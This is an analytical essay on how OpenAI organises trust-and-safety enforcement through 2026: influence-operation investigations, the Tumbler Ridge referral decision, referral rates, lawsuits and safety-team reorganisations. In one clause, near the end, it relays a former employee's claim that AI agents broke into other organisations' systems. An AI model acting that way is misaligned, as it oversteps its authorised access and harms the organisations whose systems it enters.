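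In 2026 the operations group appears as User Safety and Risk Operations, and OpenAI's careers page lists its jobs under "Trust & Safety" instead of User Operations. The group may have moved out of Support, or OpenAI may only have relabeled the page. The job post *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* calls for a generalist who can take on a risk that has no procedure yet, build a simple process or an AI tool to handle it, and hand it over to others to run.

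Some of these new risks came from selling the models through other companies' cloud services. In describing the role of *Strategic Operations Lead, User Safety & Risk Operations*, OpenAI explained that such arrangements can change what signs of misuse it sees and "who owns response decisions." The lead would have to settle how OpenAI and its partners divided responsibility and how they passed warnings to each other. OpenAI had faced much the same problem with Latitude in 2021, when the people misusing its model were Latitude's customers.

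None of these advertisements names the head of operations, and neither do the news reports from the period.

### Ben Nimmo and the misuse reports

The investigators are more visible because they publish. Their best-known member is Ben Nimmo, who joined in February 2024 from Meta, where he had led global threat intelligence. He had earlier helped expose Russian and Chinese propaganda networks on social media. His title at OpenAI is principal investigator, not head of the team, and none of these sources names the head.

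About three months after Nimmo started, OpenAI published a report on operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its tools for propaganda. Nimmo named one of them "Bad Grammar." Its operators carelessly posted ChatGPT's refusals as if they were ordinary comments, according to an October 2024 profile in the Sun Journal. In June he briefed US officials in Washington. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published in October, reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year. Some involved activities other than propaganda, such as a person in Iran using ChatGPT to refine malicious software for Android phones.

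A classifier that reads one text at a time would have difficulty detecting much of this. In a June 2026 talk published by OpenAI (2026), Nimmo compared a voter who asks ChatGPT for a tweet supporting a candidate with a foreign agent who asks for almost the same tweet and posts it from a fake American account. Refusing both requests would block a great deal of ordinary political speech, so investigators look at behavior. His colleague Albert Zhang described a network that posed as Americans complaining about data centers and electricity prices. Its operators wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and worked during Beijing office hours. They also used ChatGPT to edit reports suggesting that their company worked for provincial governments in China.

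In 2024 OpenAI found a single customer using its API to write replies for what looked like hundreds of social media accounts, giving the model a different personality for each. After OpenAI banned the operation, the accounts went silent for about ten weeks, then returned with text from another source. Some months later Anthropic reported that it had caught the same operation using its models, as Nimmo recalled in OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025).

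It is harder to judge how well the team does overall, because OpenAI chooses what to publish and can't count operations it doesn't detect. Nimmo said in 2024 that none of the posts he had found went viral. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, said in the same profile that Nimmo works for a corporation and has "certain incentives to downplay the impact." OpenAI also had only a handful of full-time threat investigators then, far fewer than Meta. The later examples support Nimmo's view that many of these campaigns reach almost nobody. Zhang said some of the data center posts had about three views, and he suspected that two of those came from him and Nimmo.

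### Specialists without a common head

The argument for dividing the work is that it requires people with very different skills. A researcher who can train a classifier may not know how to assess a violent threat, and an investigator with 12 years' experience of extremists is wasted on routine appeals. Reviewers in a support organization also see users' complaints directly, while researchers who work on the models can correct a bad refusal in the model itself. OpenAI made a related argument in May 2024, when it wrote that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI."

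The company had also become much larger. Zico Kolter, a board member, later said that about 200 people worked on safety, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. That is more than the whole company employed when Adler arrived in December 2020. His list of safety groups, as The Verge reported it, included Safety Systems, Preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations, but not the operations staff who review accounts.

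But a single case can pass through most of these teams. Suppose the man in the earlier example really had been about to attack his former partner. Product Policy would have written the rule he broke, Safety Systems would have built the classifier that flagged him, and an operations analyst would have banned him. An investigator might then have assessed how dangerous he was, and lawyers might have weighed in before anybody called the police. If the warning came too late, each manager could truthfully say their team had done its part.

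In a 2026 memo that WIRED quoted, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged a problem of this general kind, writing of "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." He was explaining a reorganization of safety research, so the remark is only indirect evidence about the people who police users.

The objection seems stronger to me than the defense, because specialist teams can still report to one person. Willner's team already included both policy work and engineering. The need for specialists is a reason to have several teams, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped looking for someone to lead them.

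## Enforcement disputes and new reorganizations, September 2025 to December 2026

Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president, led Product Policy, the team that wrote OpenAI's usage policies. Beiermeister had worked at Meta and spent seven years at Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to TechSpot. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults," reversing a ban that dated from Adler's time and was one of the company's oldest content rules. The erotica would be text only, and OpenAI planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026.

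### Beiermeister's dismissal

Beiermeister told colleagues that she opposed this "adult mode." She also thought OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content and its measures to keep adult material from teenagers were too weak, Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider.

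OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She told the Journal the allegation was "absolutely false." OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised."

Landymore found the dismissal suspicious and noted that Beiermeister had started a mentoring program for women at the company in early 2025, but the program does not show whether she discriminated against anyone. The timing could fit either retaliation or an unrelated complaint, and neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider tell which it was. It is clearer that Product Policy did not make the final decision on the rules it wrote. Its vice president and an advisory council both objected to a major change, and OpenAI still planned to make it.

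Neither Landymore nor TechSpot names a successor.

OpenAI gave the engineering side of enforcement an executive in September 2025, when it bought Statsig, a company that makes tools for testing software features, and appointed its founder, Vijaye Raji, as chief technology officer of Applications. Raji's responsibilities included "infrastructure and Integrity," according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*. Built In took this to mean the Integrity team in *OpenAI Acquires Statsig, Names Its Founder CTO of Applications* (2025). He was also to run product engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so somebody else probably manages Integrity from day to day. Raji reported to Fidji Simo, the head of Applications, who stepped down in July 2026 for health reasons.

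### The Tumbler Ridge account

In 2025 OpenAI's investigators were mainly looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. One of the hardest cases that year instead concerned a single user who wrote about violence.

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the conversations. About a dozen employees then debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some employees thought the writing pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to,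 and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside the company.

A spokeswoman later said that the conversations had not met the company's criteria for referral to law enforcement, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) attributes these details to the authorities. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. OpenAI has said that Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban and kept using ChatGPT, and that it did not know about this account until after the shooting.

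The attack came eight months after the conversations, so the leaders may have been right, under the company's own rule, that no attack was imminent. Lawyers for the victims allege that the investigators had found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people," but even if they had, the rule also required the threat to be imminent. The failure may therefore lie less in how people applied the rule than in the rule itself, which did not cover a user who seemed dangerous but had given no sign of when she might act.

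The ban closed one account but did not stop her from opening another, and it left OpenAI believing that it had dealt with the case.

It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, because nobody can say what the police would have done with it. The local police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, so another warning might have changed little. I think the best argument for reporting her is that a referral would have combined what the police knew about the guns with what OpenAI knew about the conversations, and the two together would have looked worse than either did alone.

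Altman apologized to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police when OpenAI first flagged the account. In April 2026 the company said it had strengthened its safeguards, and it published *Our commitment to community safety*. *Our commitment to community safety* described how OpenAI detects threats and mentioned guidance from psychiatrists, civil liberties experts and law enforcement experts. In the passage that Bond quotes, the company wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." These are the same two conditions as before, so if OpenAI now refers more cases, the change must come mostly from how its staff interpret the conditions.

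OpenAI already alerted parents to certain dangers if they had linked their account to their child's. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, the company extended these alerts to cases where it has deactivated a linked account over violent threats or acts of violence. This gives OpenAI an option between a silent ban and a call to the police, but only for families that have linked their accounts.

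### Fifteen to thirty referrals a year

In May 2026, the Journal reported that OpenAI staff had disagreed about such cases more generally. According to Inshorts' brief summary of the report, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, some staff at a meeting pushed to alert the authorities more often than the typical 15 to 30 times a year, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy.

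That is one referral every two to three and a half weeks, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI reports child sexual exploitation far more often. It sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for such material between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The law requires companies to report the exploitation material they find, and a reviewer can usually tell what an image shows, whereas assessing a violent threat requires predicting what somebody will do. The gap is therefore not in itself evidence of neglect.

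Such predictions are often wrong, even when skilled people make them. Suppose that reviewers see violent conversations from 10,000 users in a year, and that ten of those users will attack somebody. Reviewers who recognize nine of the ten, and wrongly suspect only 5 percent of the others, would report nine attackers and about 500 harmless people. Fewer than 2 percent of the people they reported would be dangerous. With a much stricter threshold, they might report only 20 harmless people, but also only three of the attackers. These numbers are invented, but any company that looks for rare attackers among many users faces the same trade-off.

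The privacy argument therefore includes the harm that reporting users to the police can cause. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a user and their family. According to Futurism, many readers who learned in 2025 that the company might report users objected that armed officers can make a mental-health crisis worse. Futurism also asked how OpenAI would stop people from typing threats in somebody else's name to send the police to that person's home. People also tell chatbots things that they tell nobody else, and some may stop if they think the police could read them.

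But OpenAI's reviewers have read a conversation by the time anybody discusses a referral, so the user has already lost some privacy. The company could also refer several times as many people without coming near the hundreds in the invented example. I think the lawyers had a good case against a low threshold, but a weaker one against a threshold somewhat below the one OpenAI used in June 2025. The summary of the May report does not include how many more referrals the staff wanted, and that number would make a large difference.

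A suit in California alleges the opposite mistake, that reviewers lifted a ban they should have kept. The plaintiff, who is suing as Jane Doe, says that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The next day, she says, a human safety team reviewed the account and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. She says that when she then sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing to restrict him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported that the police eventually arrested the man, and that he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her allegations are accurate, the failure occurred in routine account review,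 well before OpenAI would have had to decide whether to call the police.

### Who decided not to call the police?

The Journal's February report attributed the decision to unnamed "leaders". Families of victims sued OpenAI and Altman in the following months, and on September 2, 2026, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. The new plaintiffs alleged that the Intelligence and Investigations team had recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, had overruled it.

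Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads global affairs. In one complaint, the plaintiffs alleged that the decision was made by "Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command," with Altman's approval. They made the claim "on information and belief," the phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but can't yet prove. They did not name Lehane as a defendant.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon also denied that public relations had played any part. He said that the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department both report to him, and that they set the standards for referrals and apply them to difficult cases. Claims Journal (2026) carried the same denial.

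This is the clearest public statement of who is responsible for law-enforcement referrals at OpenAI, and the company made it only because, in Kwon's view, somebody had accused the wrong person. It also means that the investigators and lawyers whose disagreement was described in the May report had the same boss, at least by September. But Kwon did not say who made the decision in June 2025, or whether the same reporting lines applied then. The plaintiffs have named someone without offering public proof, and OpenAI has denied that this person made the decision but has not said who did. The courts may eventually find out through sworn testimony and internal messages.

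Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, thinks the lack of independent oversight is a bigger problem than who makes the decisions. He told Bond that only people who profit from the technology check the safety systems, and that the law should require companies to report violent threats. Such a law would leave executives less discretion, but it would also produce more false alarms, because companies would have reason to over-report to avoid penalties.

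### The research teams change hands

While the lawsuits were pending, OpenAI reorganized the researchers who build classifiers and train models to refuse harmful requests. In July 2026 Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese, according to WIRED.

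Because OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reported critics' objection that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Their worry is reasonable, but later events have not supported it. Under the new structure, OpenAI slowed one model in August because of its hacking abilities and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

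The merger has a less obvious drawback for enforcement. It brought the people who build classifiers closer to the people who train models, but not closer to the investigators, who report to Kwon, or to the Integrity engineers under Raji. When an investigator finds a kind of threat that the classifiers miss, the request for a better classifier has to go from one executive's staff to another's. Zico Kolter testified in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI that the company had about 200 safety staff, a figure that includes people on both sides of this organizational divide.

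The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. A spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18 that it had not, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety." In both accounts, separate people now handle separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people are still a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to studying AI self-improvement.

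Other senior people left the same summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company for less than a year. None of them is known to have been in charge of policing users.

David Robinson's resignation bears on enforcement more directly. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing its safeguards after problems appear, and that this "guarantees periodic failures." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relayed the essay from TechCrunch.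 His examples were AI agents that had broken into other organizations' systems, but the description also fits the company's handling of users, from the filters of 2021 to the alerts for parents. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the company holds back models when it needs to slow down, which is a fair reply about new models but doesn't address dangerous users of models already on sale.

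### Who holds each post in December 2026

The table gives the latest public information about each post as of December 6, 2026. Some of it is months old, and OpenAI may have made changes without announcing them.

| Work | Publicly named leader | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety as a whole | None since Willner's departure | July 2023 |
| Usage policies (Product Policy) | None since Beiermeister's dismissal | January 2026 |
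| Integrity engineering | Vijaye Raji, among other duties | September 2025 |
| Review of accounts (User Safety and Risk Operations) | None | 2026 |
| Investigations and legal department | Jason Kwon oversees both; no named head of investigations | September 2026 |
| Classifiers and model safeguards (Safety Systems) | Saachi Jain | September 2026 |
| Preparedness | Unnamed subject leads, who report to Jain | August 2026 |
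| Research and safety together | Mia Glaese | July 2026 |

Jain's title is slightly uncertain. OpenAI called the post interim in July, but its spokesperson omitted the word in August, as did Pearl when describing the cancelled release.

The list may soon need another row, because OpenAI and five other companies have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported on December 3. The pledge is not binding, and OpenAI could meet it by giving existing staff a new team name. If it appoints someone to lead the team, the main question will be whether that person has any authority over Kwon's investigators.
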